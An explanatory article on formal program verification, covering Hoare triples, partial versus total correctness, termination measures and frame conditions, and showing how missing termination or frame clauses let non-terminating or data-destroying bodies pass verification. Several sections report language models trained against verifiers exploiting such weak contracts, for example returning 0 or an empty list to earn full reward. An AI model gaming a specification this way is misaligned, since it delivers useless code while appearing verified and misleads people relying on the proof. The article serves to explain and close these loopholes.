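# Missing termination and frame conditions as loopholes in program specifications

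## What does a verified contract promise?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precise written specification. A program verifier is a tool that does this for source code. It takes a function and a formal statement of what the function must do, and either proves that the code meets the statement on every possible input, not just those somebody thought to test, or reports which parts it could not prove.

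A function's contract is its formal specification. A full contract has four parts. The precondition states what must hold before the function runs, and the postcondition states what must hold when it returns. The frame condition states which parts of memory the function may change, and the termination requirement states that it must return. Programmers often write only the precondition and the postcondition. A verifier checks code only against its contract, so a missing part can leave a specification loophole, which is behaviour that the contract permits but its author did not intend.

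### Hoare triples

The usual notation for such statements goes back to 1969, when the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out a small system of axioms and rules for proving properties of programs from their text. Its basic unit is the Hoare triple, which textbooks now write as {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code. P and Q are assertions, statements about the program's variables that are either true or false at a given moment. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. A small example is

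```
{x = 4}  x := x + 1  {x = 5}
```

Read aloud, it runs: "if x equals 4 before the assignment starts, then x equals 5 on its completion."

Each kind of statement in the language has its own rule. The assignment rule substitutes the right-hand expression for the variable in the postcondition, which gives the condition that must hold beforehand. In the example, x = 5 becomes x + 1 = 5, which is the same as x = 4, so the triple holds. Loops are harder because the number of passes isn't known in advance. Hoare's rule for them relies on a loop invariant, an assertion that every pass preserves. If the invariant holds before the loop starts, it still holds when the loop ends, and the loop's condition is then false. Together, these two facts must imply the postcondition.

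### Partial and total correctness

The word "completion" in the reading above carries a condition, and Hoare's own worked example shows what hangs on it. The program divides x by y, both non-negative integers, by subtracting y over and over:

```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y <= r do (r := r - y;  q := 1 + q)
```

When Hoare's division program runs with x = 7 and y = 2, the remainder r goes from 7 to 5 to 3 to 1 while the quotient q counts up to 3, and 7 = 1 + 2 × 3. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r < y hold on completion. The theorem also covers y = 0, although the loop then runs forever because each pass subtracts nothing. Hoare acknowledged that his rules give "no basis for a proof that a program successfully terminates", and he asked readers to add the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates" to every triple. He called the result "conditional"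 correctness.

The modern name is partial correctness. A program is partially correct if, whenever it starts in a state satisfying the precondition and stops, the postcondition holds. It is totally correct if it is partially correct and also always stops when started in a state satisfying the precondition. Write s and t for states (the values of all variables at one moment), and let "C takes s to t" mean that C, started in s, stops in t. For a program with a single possible run from each state, the definitions become:

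```
partial:  for all s and t, if P holds in s and C takes s to t, then Q holds in t
total:    for all s, if P holds in s, then C takes s to some t, and Q holds in t
```

A proof of partial correctness assumes that the program terminates. Total correctness requires proving that too. Hoare's division program is partially correct for every x and y, but it is totally correct only with the added precondition y > 0.

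### A function that returns the largest element

Take a function max that receives a non-empty array a of integers and returns a number m, which should be the largest element. Its contract might read:

```
function max(a: array of integers) returns (m: integer)
  requires  length(a) > 0
  ensures   for every k with 0 <= k < length(a):  a[k] <= m
  ensures   for some  k with 0 <= k < length(a):  a[k] = m
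```

The keyword "requires" introduces a precondition, and "ensures" introduces a postcondition. The notation follows no particular verifier, because verifiers differ in what they assume about a clause that the author leaves out. The precondition excludes the empty array, which has no element for m to equal.

Both postconditions are necessary. If the contract required only that no element exceed m, a function could return 1000 for the array [3, 9, 4]. If it required only that m be an element, the function could return 3. Together, the postconditions allow only one return value for given array contents. If m and n both satisfied them, neither could exceed the other, since both would be elements of the array, so they would be equal.

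An honest body scans the array from left to right and keeps the largest value so far:

```
  m := a[0];  i := 1;
  while i < length(a) do
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i];
    i := i + 1
```

On [3, 9, 4], the scan starts with m = 3. The element at index 1 is 9, which is larger, so m becomes 9. The element at index 2 is 4, so m doesn't change. Then i equals 3, the loop ends, and the function returns 9. No element exceeds 9, and the element at index 1 equals it.

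To cover every input, not just that one, the verifier needs a loop invariant: i lies between 1 and the length of the array, no element before index i exceeds m, and some element before index i equals m. The invariant holds at the start because the only element before index 1 is a[0], and m equals it. Each pass through the loop preserves it. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so the elements before index i are all the elements, and the invariant implies the postcondition. A verifier breaks this argument into separate logical statements, called proof obligations, and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. The solver handles the routine logic, but somebody usually still has to supply the invariant.

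### Checking one function at a time

A verifier that re-examined the body of every function at every call would soon become too slow to use. Most program verifiers therefore work modularly. They check each function against its own contract and analyze calls to it relying only on that contract. Hoare described the idea in 1969. The proof of a subroutine serves as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that meets the same criterion.

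Under a contract, the caller must prove the precondition and may then assume the postcondition, while the function's body may assume the precondition and must establish the postcondition. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, gives the example of a function Abs, which is meant to compute the absolute value of a number. Its body is correct, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. When a caller computes Abs(3) and asserts that the result is 3, Dafny rejects the assertion because it checks the caller using only the postcondition of Abs, not its body.

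The guide then replaces the body with one that returns 0 for every input. Dafny accepts this too, because the postcondition only requires the result to be at least zero. A contract describes every body that satisfies it, not just the intended one. The guide fixes this by strengthening the postcondition so that only the absolute value satisfies it.

This benefits callers, because whatever they prove about their own code stays true when someone swaps one conforming body for another. But it is a risk for whoever commissioned the function, because a rewrite can lose a property that the intended body has but the contract does not require, and still pass verification.

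### A person writes the contract, a model writes the rest

Writing invariants and other proof hints used to take so much expert labour that verification was limited to a few critical components, such as kernels and cryptographic code. Language models have reduced that labour. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) named the task of generating verified code from a formal specification "vericoding", and imagined a future in which people write only specifications. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

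*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the arrangement in its plainest form. It divides a verified program into the specification, the implementation and the proof annotations (the invariants and hints the verifier needs). The model receives the specification and must return it unchanged. It writes the other two parts, submits them to the verifier, reads which obligations failed and where, and revises, for up to 20 turns. One example is a search function whose three postconditions together require it to return the first position of a given number in an array, or the array's length if the number is absent. After training, the system produced verified solutions for 93.5% of the held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and for all of those from SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from changes to real Python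 projects.

The person does not have to write the contract alone. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code drafts the specifications, code and proofs, and a human reviews what the verifier must prove. In GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, two reviewers instead approve a plain-language record of intent. The tool turns as much of that record as it can into clauses for Verus, a verifier for Rust, and Verus checks the agent's code against them.

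These schemes all aim to spare people from reading code. An agent can produce tens or hundreds of thousands of lines in one sitting, and, as GitHub Next observes, reviewers end up skimming them. If the verifier is sound, and the model has neither altered the contract nor added an unproved assumption, then the body cannot violate the contract, and nobody needs to read it to look for violations. A person still has to judge whether the contract requires the right things. The contract is usually shorter than the code, but it can still be long. Ma and colleagues report a median specification length of 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

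A verifier checks a program only against its contract, so if no person reviews the program, nobody notices what the contract omits. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose contract requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark contains 182 Dafny contracts that do not match the English requirements beside them, and in every case the program verifies.

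Such gaps did less harm when the person writing the body also knew what it was for. A programmer asked for a sorting function will write one, even under a contract that would accept less. Training against a verifier removes that protection, since it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, and the easiest acceptable body is often not the intended one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training a model to write Dafny code with rewards based on the verifier's response. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then examined the outputs for five logged tasks. In one, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's solution was to return 0. The Dafny guide had used the same body as a teaching example, but here training produced it and it received full reward. Tan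 concluded that the reward had "optimized exactly the formal objective it was given". Five tasks are too few to show how common this failure is, but the case shows how it happens. Bursuc and colleagues give a rough idea of how common such gaps are, reporting that about 9% of the specifications were too weak in a hand-checked sample of successful outputs.

Developers can stop a model from tampering with the contract. Ma and colleagues' system compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and penalises any change. But this comparison doesn't catch omissions in the original contract, so any loopholes they create remain.

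Termination and framing are easy to leave out, partly because people who work with contracts do not always count them among a contract's guarantees. Ma and colleagues list preconditions, postconditions, datatype invariants and lemma statements as the specification. They place termination measures, which are values that shrink on every pass of a loop and so show that it must end, among the annotations that the model writes. Amster and colleagues define the contract as the function's declaration with its "requires" and "ensures" clauses. They dropped four test cases in which only framing clauses remained, reasoning that these guarantee nothing.

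The contract for max is similar. It completely specifies the returned number but doesn't require the function to return, and one candidate body loops forever. It also doesn't restrict what the function may change before returning. No line includes the array's contents before the call, and another candidate body overwrites the array.

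## Why does a program that never stops satisfy any postcondition?

A postcondition restricts the state in which a function returns. A function that runs forever never reaches such a state, so it cannot violate the postcondition. A verifier that checks only partial correctness will therefore accept an endless loop as an implementation of any contract, including the one for max. This follows from Hoare's rules and does not require a bug in the tool.

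### Deriving "false" from a loop

Written with triples, Hoare's rule for loops is:

```
if    {P and B}  S  {P}
then  {P}  while B do S  {P and not B}
```

B is the loop's condition, S its body and P the invariant.

Now let B be "true", so that the loop never ends, and let S be skip, a statement that does nothing. For the invariant, also take "true", the assertion that every state satisfies. The derivation has four lines:

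```
1.  {true and true}  skip  {true}                    "true" holds in every state
2.  {true}  while true do skip  {true and not true}  loop rule, from line 1
3.  {true}  while true do skip  {false}              "true and not true" is "false"
4.  {P}  while true do skip  {Q}                     for any P and Q
```

The last line uses Hoare's rules of consequence, which let a proof replace a precondition with a stronger one and a postcondition with a weaker one. These replacements are valid here because every P implies "true" and "false" implies every Q. Software Foundations' *Hoare Logic, Part I*, a textbook chapter with machine-checked proofs, includes this derivation as a theorem for all P and Q, with the same invariant.

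Partial correctness restricts only pairs of states s and t where the program C takes s to t. An endless loop takes no state to any t, so it satisfies any postcondition.

For max, the cheating body is

```
  m := 0;
  while true do skip
```

The verifier must show that both postconditions hold after the loop, and may assume the loop's condition is false there. One proof obligation is therefore "if true is false, no element of the array exceeds m", which a solver proves immediately. On [3, 9, 4], the loop runs forever with m at 0, so no caller receives m.

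The endless loop is easier to verify than the correct scan. Someone has to find a three-part invariant for the scan, while the endless loop needs only the invariant "true". The endless loop also satisfies contracts that no terminating body could, such as one requiring both m = 1 and m = 2. A tool that ignores termination can therefore still report a verified solution when a contract contradicts itself by mistake.

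### Weakest preconditions

In 1974, Dijkstra built termination into the definition of correctness in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*. He observed that Hoare's preconditions ensure that a program "will not produce the wrong result (but may fail to terminate)". Dijkstra's weakest precondition, wp(S, R), describes exactly the starting states from which the program S is certain to stop in a state satisfying the postcondition R.

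The weakest liberal precondition, wlp(S, R), leaves out the certainty of stopping. It describes the states from which S either runs forever or stops in a state satisfying R. If crashes are set aside, one equation connects the two:

```
wp(S, R)  =  wp(S, true) and wlp(S, R)
```

Since every state satisfies "true", wp(S, true) describes the states from which S is certain to stop. The equation therefore splits total correctness into termination and partial correctness. For the endless loop, the two preconditions are as far apart as they can be:

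```
wlp(while true do skip, R)  =  true     for every R
wp (while true do skip, R)  =  false    for every R
```

Dijkstra's definition of wp for loops shows where the "false" comes from. Let H(k) hold in the states from which the loop is certain to stop within k passes with R true. H(0) is "R and not B", because a loop that makes no passes must start with its condition false. Here B is "true", so H(0) is "false". For larger k, a state satisfies H(k) if it satisfies H(0) or if one pass leads to a state satisfying H(k−1). Since skip changes nothing, H(1) is "false" too, and so is every later H(k). The weakest precondition requires H(k) to hold for some k, so no state satisfies it.

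Dijkstra also stated a "Law of the Excluded Miracle", that wp(S, false) is "false" for every program S. No program can be certain to stop in a state that satisfies "false", because no such state exists. The liberal version doesn't obey this law, since wlp(S, false) describes exactly the states from which S never stops. Under partial correctness, proving the postcondition "false" therefore proves that the function never returns.

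### A function that calls itself

A cheating body does not need a loop. Under modular verification, max can simply call itself:

```
  m := max(a)
```

At the recursive call, the verifier checks the precondition that the array is non-empty, which the body is already allowed to assume. The verifier then assumes the call's postcondition, that m is the largest element. This is also what the body must establish, so the proof succeeds by relying on the contract it was meant to justify.

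Despite the circularity, the reasoning is valid for partial correctness. If a run of a recursive function stops, its calls nest to a finite depth. The innermost call returns without making another, so its result does not depend on any assumed contract. That justifies the assumption made by the call around it, and so on outwards. When max does nothing but call itself, there is no innermost call and no run stops, so no run can violate the postcondition.

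Searching the code for "while true" would miss this body. It would also miss two functions that call each other, each of which looks like ordinary delegation.

### The Frama-C case of 2008

A user of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, met this result in practice on 23 October 2008. Pariente (2008), in *Partial correctness explained to children!*, a message sent to the project's mailing list from an address at the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, gave a function g this contract:

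```
requires \valid(p);  assigns *p;  ensures *p==4;
```

The precondition is that p points to usable memory. The "assigns" clause, a frame condition, allows g to change only the integer stored at p. The postcondition is that this integer equals 4 when g returns. The contract lacks only a termination requirement. The body of g is `while(1) *p=3;`, which writes 3 forever.

Pariente used Jessie, a Frama-C plug-in that turned annotated C code into proof obligations, and automatic provers proved all of them. One obligation was to show 3==4, and its hypotheses included true=false, the negated loop condition. Pariente asked whether that hypothesis came from the endless loop, and what would happen to users who forgot to annotate their loops: "Nothing can tell them that they might prove anything as post-condition?"

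Moy (2008), who worked on Jessie, replied in the same thread that the postcondition referred to an unreachable state, in which every proposition is true. Jessie required a proof of termination only for loops with a variant (another name for a termination measure) and did not warn when one was missing, so an author could avoid the check by omitting the variant. The developers had not yet decided whether to make termination checking an option or the default.

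Cuoq (2008) pointed out that Frama-C's contract language, ACSL, already had a clause for termination. A function with the clause "terminates p" must stop whenever p holds at the start, and an author who wants only partial correctness can write "terminates false". Cuoq thought it bad style for a contract's meaning to depend on command-line options. Moy answered that he was describing Jessie's default, not proposing to change ACSL. The same contract therefore required more under ACSL's definition than Jessie checked. Pariente still asked for an option that would force users to write "terminates" clauses for functions with loops or recursion.

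In May 2009 Pariente filed nearly the same example in the project's bug tracker, as *Jessie: infinite or not annotated loops*. The developers rated it minor and later marked it fixed. That December, Marché (2009) explained in *unproven VC with newer why version* that the tool behind Jessie, called Why, had not checked termination for loops without a variant up to version 2.21. From version 2.22, it required a termination proof for every loop. A user had complained that people could see every obligation proved and wrongly conclude that the program was correct.

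Under the stricter default, a user named Jens Gerlach had an obligation that the new version could not prove. Marché advised him to add the variant n-i to the loop. Because demand seemed high, Marché also announced two opt-outs, one that ignored termination and one that restored the old behaviour. Marché (2010), in *Non-terminating loops*, described the aim of the default as total correctness for any program whose obligations are all proved. According to Marché (2013), in *termination*, Jessie still ignored the "terminates" clause that year and printed a warning.

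### Callers of a function that never returns

Suppose a function halt has the postcondition "false" and an endless loop as its body. A caller might contain these lines:

```
  halt();
  a[0] := 1000;
  assert 1 = 2
```

After the call, the verifier may assume "false", so it accepts the assertion and anything else that follows. It reports this code as verified, although the code never runs and its contents don't affect the result.

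A reader who sees "ensures false" in a contract has reason to be suspicious, but the contract of the looping max is reasonable. It implies, for instance, that subtracting m from any element gives a result of at most zero, though execution never gets past the call. A caller will hang even if all its own loops have termination measures, so a termination proof for one function depends on termination proofs for every function it calls.

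A program verified for partial correctness never returns a wrong answer, which is still a useful guarantee. For some purposes, hanging is better than silently returning a wrong number. But the guarantee holds only if any endless loop is in the code that runs.

### Non-terminating ghost code

Ghost code exists only for the proof, and the compiler removes it before the program runs. Suppose a verifier did not check that ghost functions terminate. An author could then write:

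```
ghost function absurd()  ensures false
  absurd()
```

The function borrows its own unproved contract, as the recursive max did, and so the verifier accepts it. The author can now give max this body:

```
  m := 0;
  absurd()
```

The verifier may assume "false" after the ghost call, so both postconditions of max follow. The compiler then deletes the call. The remaining code sets m to 0 and returns, so the verified function returns 0 on [3, 9, 4]. A termination check on the executable code would not help, because that code terminates.

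Definitions used in proofs carry the same risk. *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel*, in the Verus guide, gives the example of a function bogus(i) defined as bogus(i) + 1. If Verus accepted this definition, it would treat it as an equation true for every i. Then bogus(3) would equal bogus(3) + 1, and subtracting bogus(3) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Any contract on any program would follow from that contradiction.

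Verus rejects the definition because the recursion never ends. The guide contrasts it with triangle(n), which adds the numbers from 1 to n by computing n + triangle(n − 1) and stops at 0. Its definition declares n as the measure. Each recursive call must lower the measure by at least 1 without taking it below 0, so the recursion must end. In a proof, a recursive ghost call serves as an induction hypothesis, and the measure ensures that it applies to a smaller case. Without a measure, one could prove a statement by assuming it.

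Omitting the termination check for executable code therefore weakens what a contract guarantees, but omitting it for ghost code means the verifier's results can't be trusted.

### The loop rule for total correctness

The repair is to add a termination measure to the loop rule. Manna and Pnueli (1975), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended Hoare's method to total correctness, and Dijkstra's paper gives a version that uses an integer as the measure. In the notation of Hoare triples, with t an integer expression over the program's variables, it becomes:

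```
if    {P and B and t = n}  S  {P and t < n}    for every integer n
and   P and B together imply  t >= 0
then  {P}  while B do S  {P and not B},  and the loop stops
```

The triples now also require S to stop. Every pass lowers t by at least 1, and no pass can begin with t below zero, so a loop that starts with t = 10 can make at most 11 passes.

The honest body of max has the measure t = length(a) − i. On [3, 9, 4] its values are:

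| Moment | i | m | t | i < length(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| After one pass | 2 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| After two passes | 3 | 9 | 0 | no |

A pass begins only if i < length(a), so t is at least 1 at that point. The pass adds 1 to i and doesn't change the length of the array, so t falls by exactly 1. An array of a million elements takes 999,999 passes.

The loop `while true do skip` has no measure. The rule requires t to be smaller after each pass, but skip changes nothing, so t keeps the same value whatever expression the author chooses. In `while true do i := i + 1`, the expression −i shrinks on every pass, but it fails the lower bound because it drops below zero and keeps falling. The measure in Hoare's division program is r, which never shrinks when y = 0, so the proof correctly fails. For recursion, the measure must be smaller at the inner call than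 at the outer one, which rules out `m := max(a)` because it passes on the same array.

The University of Scranton course notes *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models* break a loop proof into five obligations. Three concern the invariant and establish partial correctness. The other two, that a quantity t is bounded and that it decreases, establish termination. A tool can leave out those two, as Jessie did in 2008, and still give a complete proof of partial correctness.

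A language model can write the measure instead of the person who writes the contract, as in the system of Ma and colleagues, because the verifier rejects a wrong measure. But the requirement to provide one must be outside the model's control. Under Jessie's old default, a model could have avoided the check by leaving the measure out.

### Why no tool can prove termination for every program that stops

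In principle, the number of steps left is a measure for any program that always stops. But to use it, somebody has to write it as a formula and prove that it shrinks, which can be as hard as proving termination.

No tool can do this for every terminating program. Consider programs that take a natural number and return one. Imagine a tool that searches systematically through all such programs, all candidate measures and all proofs, and lists each program that it has proved to stop on every input. Call the listed programs f0, f1, f2 and so on. Now write a program g that does the following with its input n:

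1. Run the tool until it has listed fn.
2. Run fn on n.
3. Add 1 to the result and return it.

If the tool's proofs are sound, g always stops. The tool eventually lists fn, since the list includes infinitely many trivial programs such as "return 0" and "return 1", and fn stops on every input. Suppose g were on the list, say as f5. Then g(5) would equal f5(5) + 1, which is g(5) + 1, but no number equals itself plus 1. So g is missing from the list even though it always stops. A stronger tool would have a longer list, but the same construction would produce another program missing from that list. Alan Turing used a related argument in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops.

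Short loops can be hard too. This one halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds 1:

```
while n > 1 do
  if n is even then n := n / 2 else n := 3 * n + 1
```

Starting from n = 7, the loop stops after 16 passes. Starting from n = 27, it takes 111 passes and n rises as high as 9,232, so n itself can't serve as the measure that proves the loop stops. Proving that it stops for every positive n amounts to proving the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for decades. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to find a measure in easy cases and otherwise require the programmer to supply one. A verifier can then avoid accepting any program that runs forever, although it will reject some that stop.

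Testing cannot replace the proof. One bad output refutes a postcondition, as when max returns 3 for [3, 9, 4]. But if max has been running for an hour, it might still return a second later. Waiting can show that a program stops on a given input, but not that it never will. A tester who records the program's entire state can sometimes show that it never stops, because a deterministic program with no outside input will repeat itself forever if it returns to an earlier state, as Pariente's loop does. This method fails for a loop that counts upwards without limit, which never returns to an earlier state. Test suites normally use a time limit, such as "returns within ten seconds", which is a different requirement that a test can refute.

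### Why an equation cannot express termination

An author might try to require termination through one more postcondition. In a logic where every function is total, meaning that it has a value for every argument, the obvious formula is empty:

```
there exists a value r such that  f(x) = r
```

Choosing f(x) as r proves it. The equation becomes f(x) = f(x), which is true of every f, whether or not a program computing f would ever stop.

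Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, has a logic of this kind. Bursuc and colleagues print a Lean task, LC0033, that asks for a program to sort a list of integers and remove duplicates. Below a comment reading "program termination", its specification requires that there exist a result such that

```
implementation l = result  ∧  spec result
```

Here l is the input list, ∧ means "and", and spec contains the conditions on the output. Only the equation could concern termination. If we substitute implementation l for result, the whole requirement becomes spec (implementation l), the same as it would be without the termination clause.

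The model's solution confirms this. Its program returns the empty list for every input. The proof gives the empty list as the result and proves the equation with `rfl`, Lean's proof that any value equals itself. Another task in the paper, LC0045, concerns a variant of the Fibonacci numbers and has the same clause. The model wrote a correct program for that task and also proved the clause with `rfl`, so the clause did not distinguish a useless program from a correct one.

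The loophole in LC0033 lets a program return an empty list. Such a program stops at once, so it doesn't exploit non-termination. Instead, it exploits a clause that requires a number to be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. When the result is empty, no number is in it or occurs once in it, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every number and the clause holds.

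Lean checks termination when it accepts a definition, by requiring a proof that the recursion ends. A programmer can opt out by marking a function "partial". Lean's logic then treats it as an unknown function of the right type, with no equations describing what it computes. `rfl` still proves the "program termination" clause for such a function, even if the function only calls itself. The conditions in spec would normally be unprovable for it, which limits the damage, but the termination clause does not help.

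A formula about termination has to refer to runs of a program, not just to the values of a function. *Formalizing Dijkstra* (Harrison, 1998) gives programs two kinds of outcome, "Loops" and "Terminates" with a final state. A program terminates from a given state if "Loops" is not one of its possible outcomes from that state, a condition that is false for an endless loop. Ordinary postconditions cannot express this condition because they describe only returned values and the contents of memory. The requirement to terminate has to come from a separate clause in the contract or from the tool's default.

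## What can code change when the contract has no frame condition?

A body for max can stop on every input, satisfy both postconditions and still return the wrong number:

```
  m := 0;  i := 0;
  while i < length(a) do
    a[i] := 0;
    i := i + 1
```

On [3, 9, 4], this body leaves the array as [0, 0, 0] and returns 0. The postconditions describe the array when the function returns, and by then no element exceeds 0 and the first element equals 0. The proof is simpler than the one for the scan that finds the real maximum. The loop invariant is that i is between 0 and the array's length and every element before index i is 0. The measure length(a) − i shows that the loop stops, so a termination check doesn't catch this body.

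With fixed-size integers, the cheat needs no loop, so nobody has to find a loop invariant. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647, so the body can store that number in a[0] and return it for every array. This satisfies the contract because every element is at most that large and a[0] equals it.

Most contract languages let an author refer to initial values, usually by writing old(e) for the value that e had when the function started. The author of max could use this to repair the postconditions:

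```
  ensures   for every k with 0 <= k < length(a):  old(a[k]) <= m
  ensures   for some  k with 0 <= k < length(a):  old(a[k]) = m
```

Now the function has to return 9. But its body can still find that value by scanning the array and then set every element to 0 before returning, so the caller loses the data even though the result is correct.

Without a frame condition, a function can also change data unrelated to its arguments. *Software Specification*, a set of course slides, uses a class Cell that holds one number x. The only postcondition of its method setX(v) is that this cell's x equals v. A program stores 5 in a cell c1 and then calls setX(10) on another cell, c2. The contract allows that call to change c1 too, as long as c2 holds 10 at the end. Similarly, if the program around max has a global variable balance, the body of max can find the largest element and also set balance to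 0. No postcondition fails, because the contract of max doesn't refer to balance.

### What a postcondition leaves open

The gap has a short formal description. Treat a state s as a table that gives a value s(l) to every memory location l. A postcondition is then a relation Q(s, t) between the initial state s and the final state t. Suppose that Q depends on the final values of only some locations, and call the set of those locations M. Then:

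```
if    Q(s, t)  and  t'(l) = t(l) for every l in M
then  Q(s, t')
```

Once a body has reached an acceptable final state, it can store any values outside M and the result is still acceptable. A single unmentioned 32-bit variable multiplies the number of acceptable final states by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The author probably meant the variable to keep the value it already had.

A frame condition adds the missing requirement. If F is the set of locations that the function may change, it reads:

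```
for every location l outside F:  t(l) = s(l)
```

Frama-C's reference for ACSL defines the "assigns" clause this way, but only for locations that exist both before and after the call, so a function may still fill memory that it allocates itself. For max, F should be empty. Then the call leaves every existing location unchanged, so a[k] equals old(a[k]) for every k. The original two postconditions therefore describe the caller's array again, and the function must return 9 on [3, 9, 4].

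The set F can depend on the program's variables, and tools evaluate it in the initial state. Suppose a contract allows a function to change i and a[i]. If a tool looked up a[i] in the final state, the body could overwrite any element and then set i to that element's index. Evaluating a[i] in the initial state settles which element may change. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs with contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), explains that this also lets callers know the possible effects before the call.

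Callers often need a fact about many locations, such as "array b is in increasing order", to stay true across a call. To check this, the verifier needs a second set, R, which contains the locations the fact depends on. If R and F share no locations, the fact is true after the call exactly when it was true before. Dafny requires programmers to declare R with a "reads" clause for the functions they use in specifications. Its manual describes a program with two arrays, one of them sorted. Without the clause, the verifier could not determine whether the sorted array was still sorted after a write to the other one.

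### The frame problem

The name "frame condition" comes from artificial intelligence. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to prove in logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed until they added the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They reckoned that n actions and m facts that can change might require mn such conditions. To avoid writing them all, they considered describing an action by the facts it changes and presuming that all others stay the same, as an assignment statement does for variables.

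Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter addressed the same problem for procedure specifications in 1993. A program with 200 procedures and 1,000 variables could need up to 200,000 statements, each specifying that one procedure leaves one variable unchanged. They proposed that the specification writer instead state, for each variable, the circumstances in which it may change. In all other circumstances, it stays the same.

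### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair needs no new kind of clause, since the author can list everything unchanged in the postcondition. For max, this works well enough for the array itself:

```
  ensures   for every k with 0 <= k < length(a):  a[k] = old(a[k])
```

A postcondition is a poor way to require that the rest of the program stay unchanged. LARA's *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, course notes from the Swiss university EPFL, uses the example of a program with three global variables, x, y and z, and a procedure inc that adds 1 to y. A complete postcondition for inc must also require x = old(x) and z = old(z). The notes object that such a list is long and that somebody has to extend it every time the program gains a variable. If nobody does, the contract allows inc to change the new variable, even though inc itself contains no error. OpenJML's tutorial adds that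 a caller may see variables that are not visible where the method is declared, so the method's contract cannot list them. *Scalable Specification and Reasoning*, a paper on open problems in program logic, calls the need to state such conditions "violently at odds with programming intuition".

The second repair is a clause that names what may change:

```
  modifies  y
```

This clause means the same as the long list for inc, but its length depends on how many variables the procedure changes, not on the size of the program. It also protects variables added to the program later. According to *Scalable Specification and Reasoning*, such clauses are a succinct solution for programs without pointers, where each variable corresponds to a location.

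With pointers, two names can refer to the same memory. Suppose a variant of max writes its result to the first element of a second array, out, and its contract contains "modifies out[0]". If a caller passes the same array as both a and out, the code is also allowed to change a[0]. The contract's author has to either accept this or rule it out with a precondition that the two arrays differ.

Data structures that grow are also hard to frame, because no fixed list of names covers all the nodes of a linked list, and the programmer may want to hide the nodes from callers. *The dynamic frames theory*, by Kassios, handles this combination of pointers and hidden data by having the contract refer to a set of locations whose membership can change while the program runs. Dafny programs usually keep such a set in a ghost field called Repr, short for "representation", and a method's contract then contains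 "modifies Repr".

The Repr set could become a loophole too. One call might add an unrelated object belonging to the caller to Repr, and the contract would then allow the next call to overwrite that object. The standard Dafny contract therefore also requires that every object added to Repr be newly allocated. Each class needs several lines like this, and Dafny has an experimental feature that inserts them.

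Smans, Jacobs and Piessens wanted to spare programmers from writing and checking those annotations. In their variant, the precondition contains access assertions, which specify the memory the function may use. The tool infers from the precondition an upper bound on the locations the function may read or write, so the contract needs no separate frame clause. Separation logic, discussed later, builds on the same idea of a footprint. Some ownership schemes are similar, in that permission to modify an object also covers the objects it owns.

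An implicit limit is harder to forget, since a function can't use a location it has no access to. But the author has to think about access in every precondition, and the limit still lets the function change any location it has write access to. If the precondition of max grants write access to the array, a body that overwrites the array stays within its footprint. To rule that body out, the author must grant only read access or add a postcondition that the contents stay the same.

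### "May not write" and "may write if it restores"

A body for max could sort the array in place, copy the last element into m and then restore the original order. Some verifiers accept this body under an empty frame condition, and others reject it.

Under the "write" reading, code may not assign to a location outside the frame, even if the value stays the same, while under the "modify" reading it may do so if it restores the original value by the end. The earlier formula expresses the "modify" reading because it compares only the initial and final states. The Dafny and Frama-C manuals both compare languages on this point, and their comparisons agree. The table adds CBMC, a C verifier, based on the *Assigns Clauses* page of the CPROVER manual.

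| Language or tool | How the author states the frame | Sort and restore with an empty frame |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | modifies | rejected |
| JML, as OpenJML reads it | assignable | rejected |
| JML, as KeY reads it | assignable | allowed |
| ACSL (Frama-C) | assigns | allowed |
| SPARK, a subset of Ada | data-flow contracts | rejected |
| CBMC | assigns | rejected |

The same keyword can have different meanings in different tools. ACSL and CBMC both use "assigns" for C code, but with opposite meanings, and the same JML clause means different things in OpenJML and KeY. An example in CPROVER's manual, a function that clears a vector's contents, shows how strict the "write" reading is. The function's frame covers the data but not the vector's size field, so verification fails at the statement `vec->size = vec->size`, even though it changes nothing.

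Tools and languages also differ over contracts with two frame clauses. In OpenJML each clause must hold on its own, so "assignable i" followed by "assignable j" forbids changes to either variable. Dafny, ACSL and CBMC would combine the clauses and permit changes to both. Anyone moving a contract between tools has to check both differences, because the same contract can permit more changes in the new tool.

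The "write" reading is easier to check because a tool or a person can look at the target of each assignment without working out any values. OpenJML's tutorial gives this reason for it. CBMC checks the targets by inserting a check before every statement that writes to memory. However, the "write" reading rejects some harmless code, including the sorting body above when nothing else runs at the same time. If another thread reads the array halfway through, that body is no longer harmless, and a frame condition that compares only the first and last states doesn't exclude the interference.

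The choice of reading also matters for functions that never return. Take this body for max:

```
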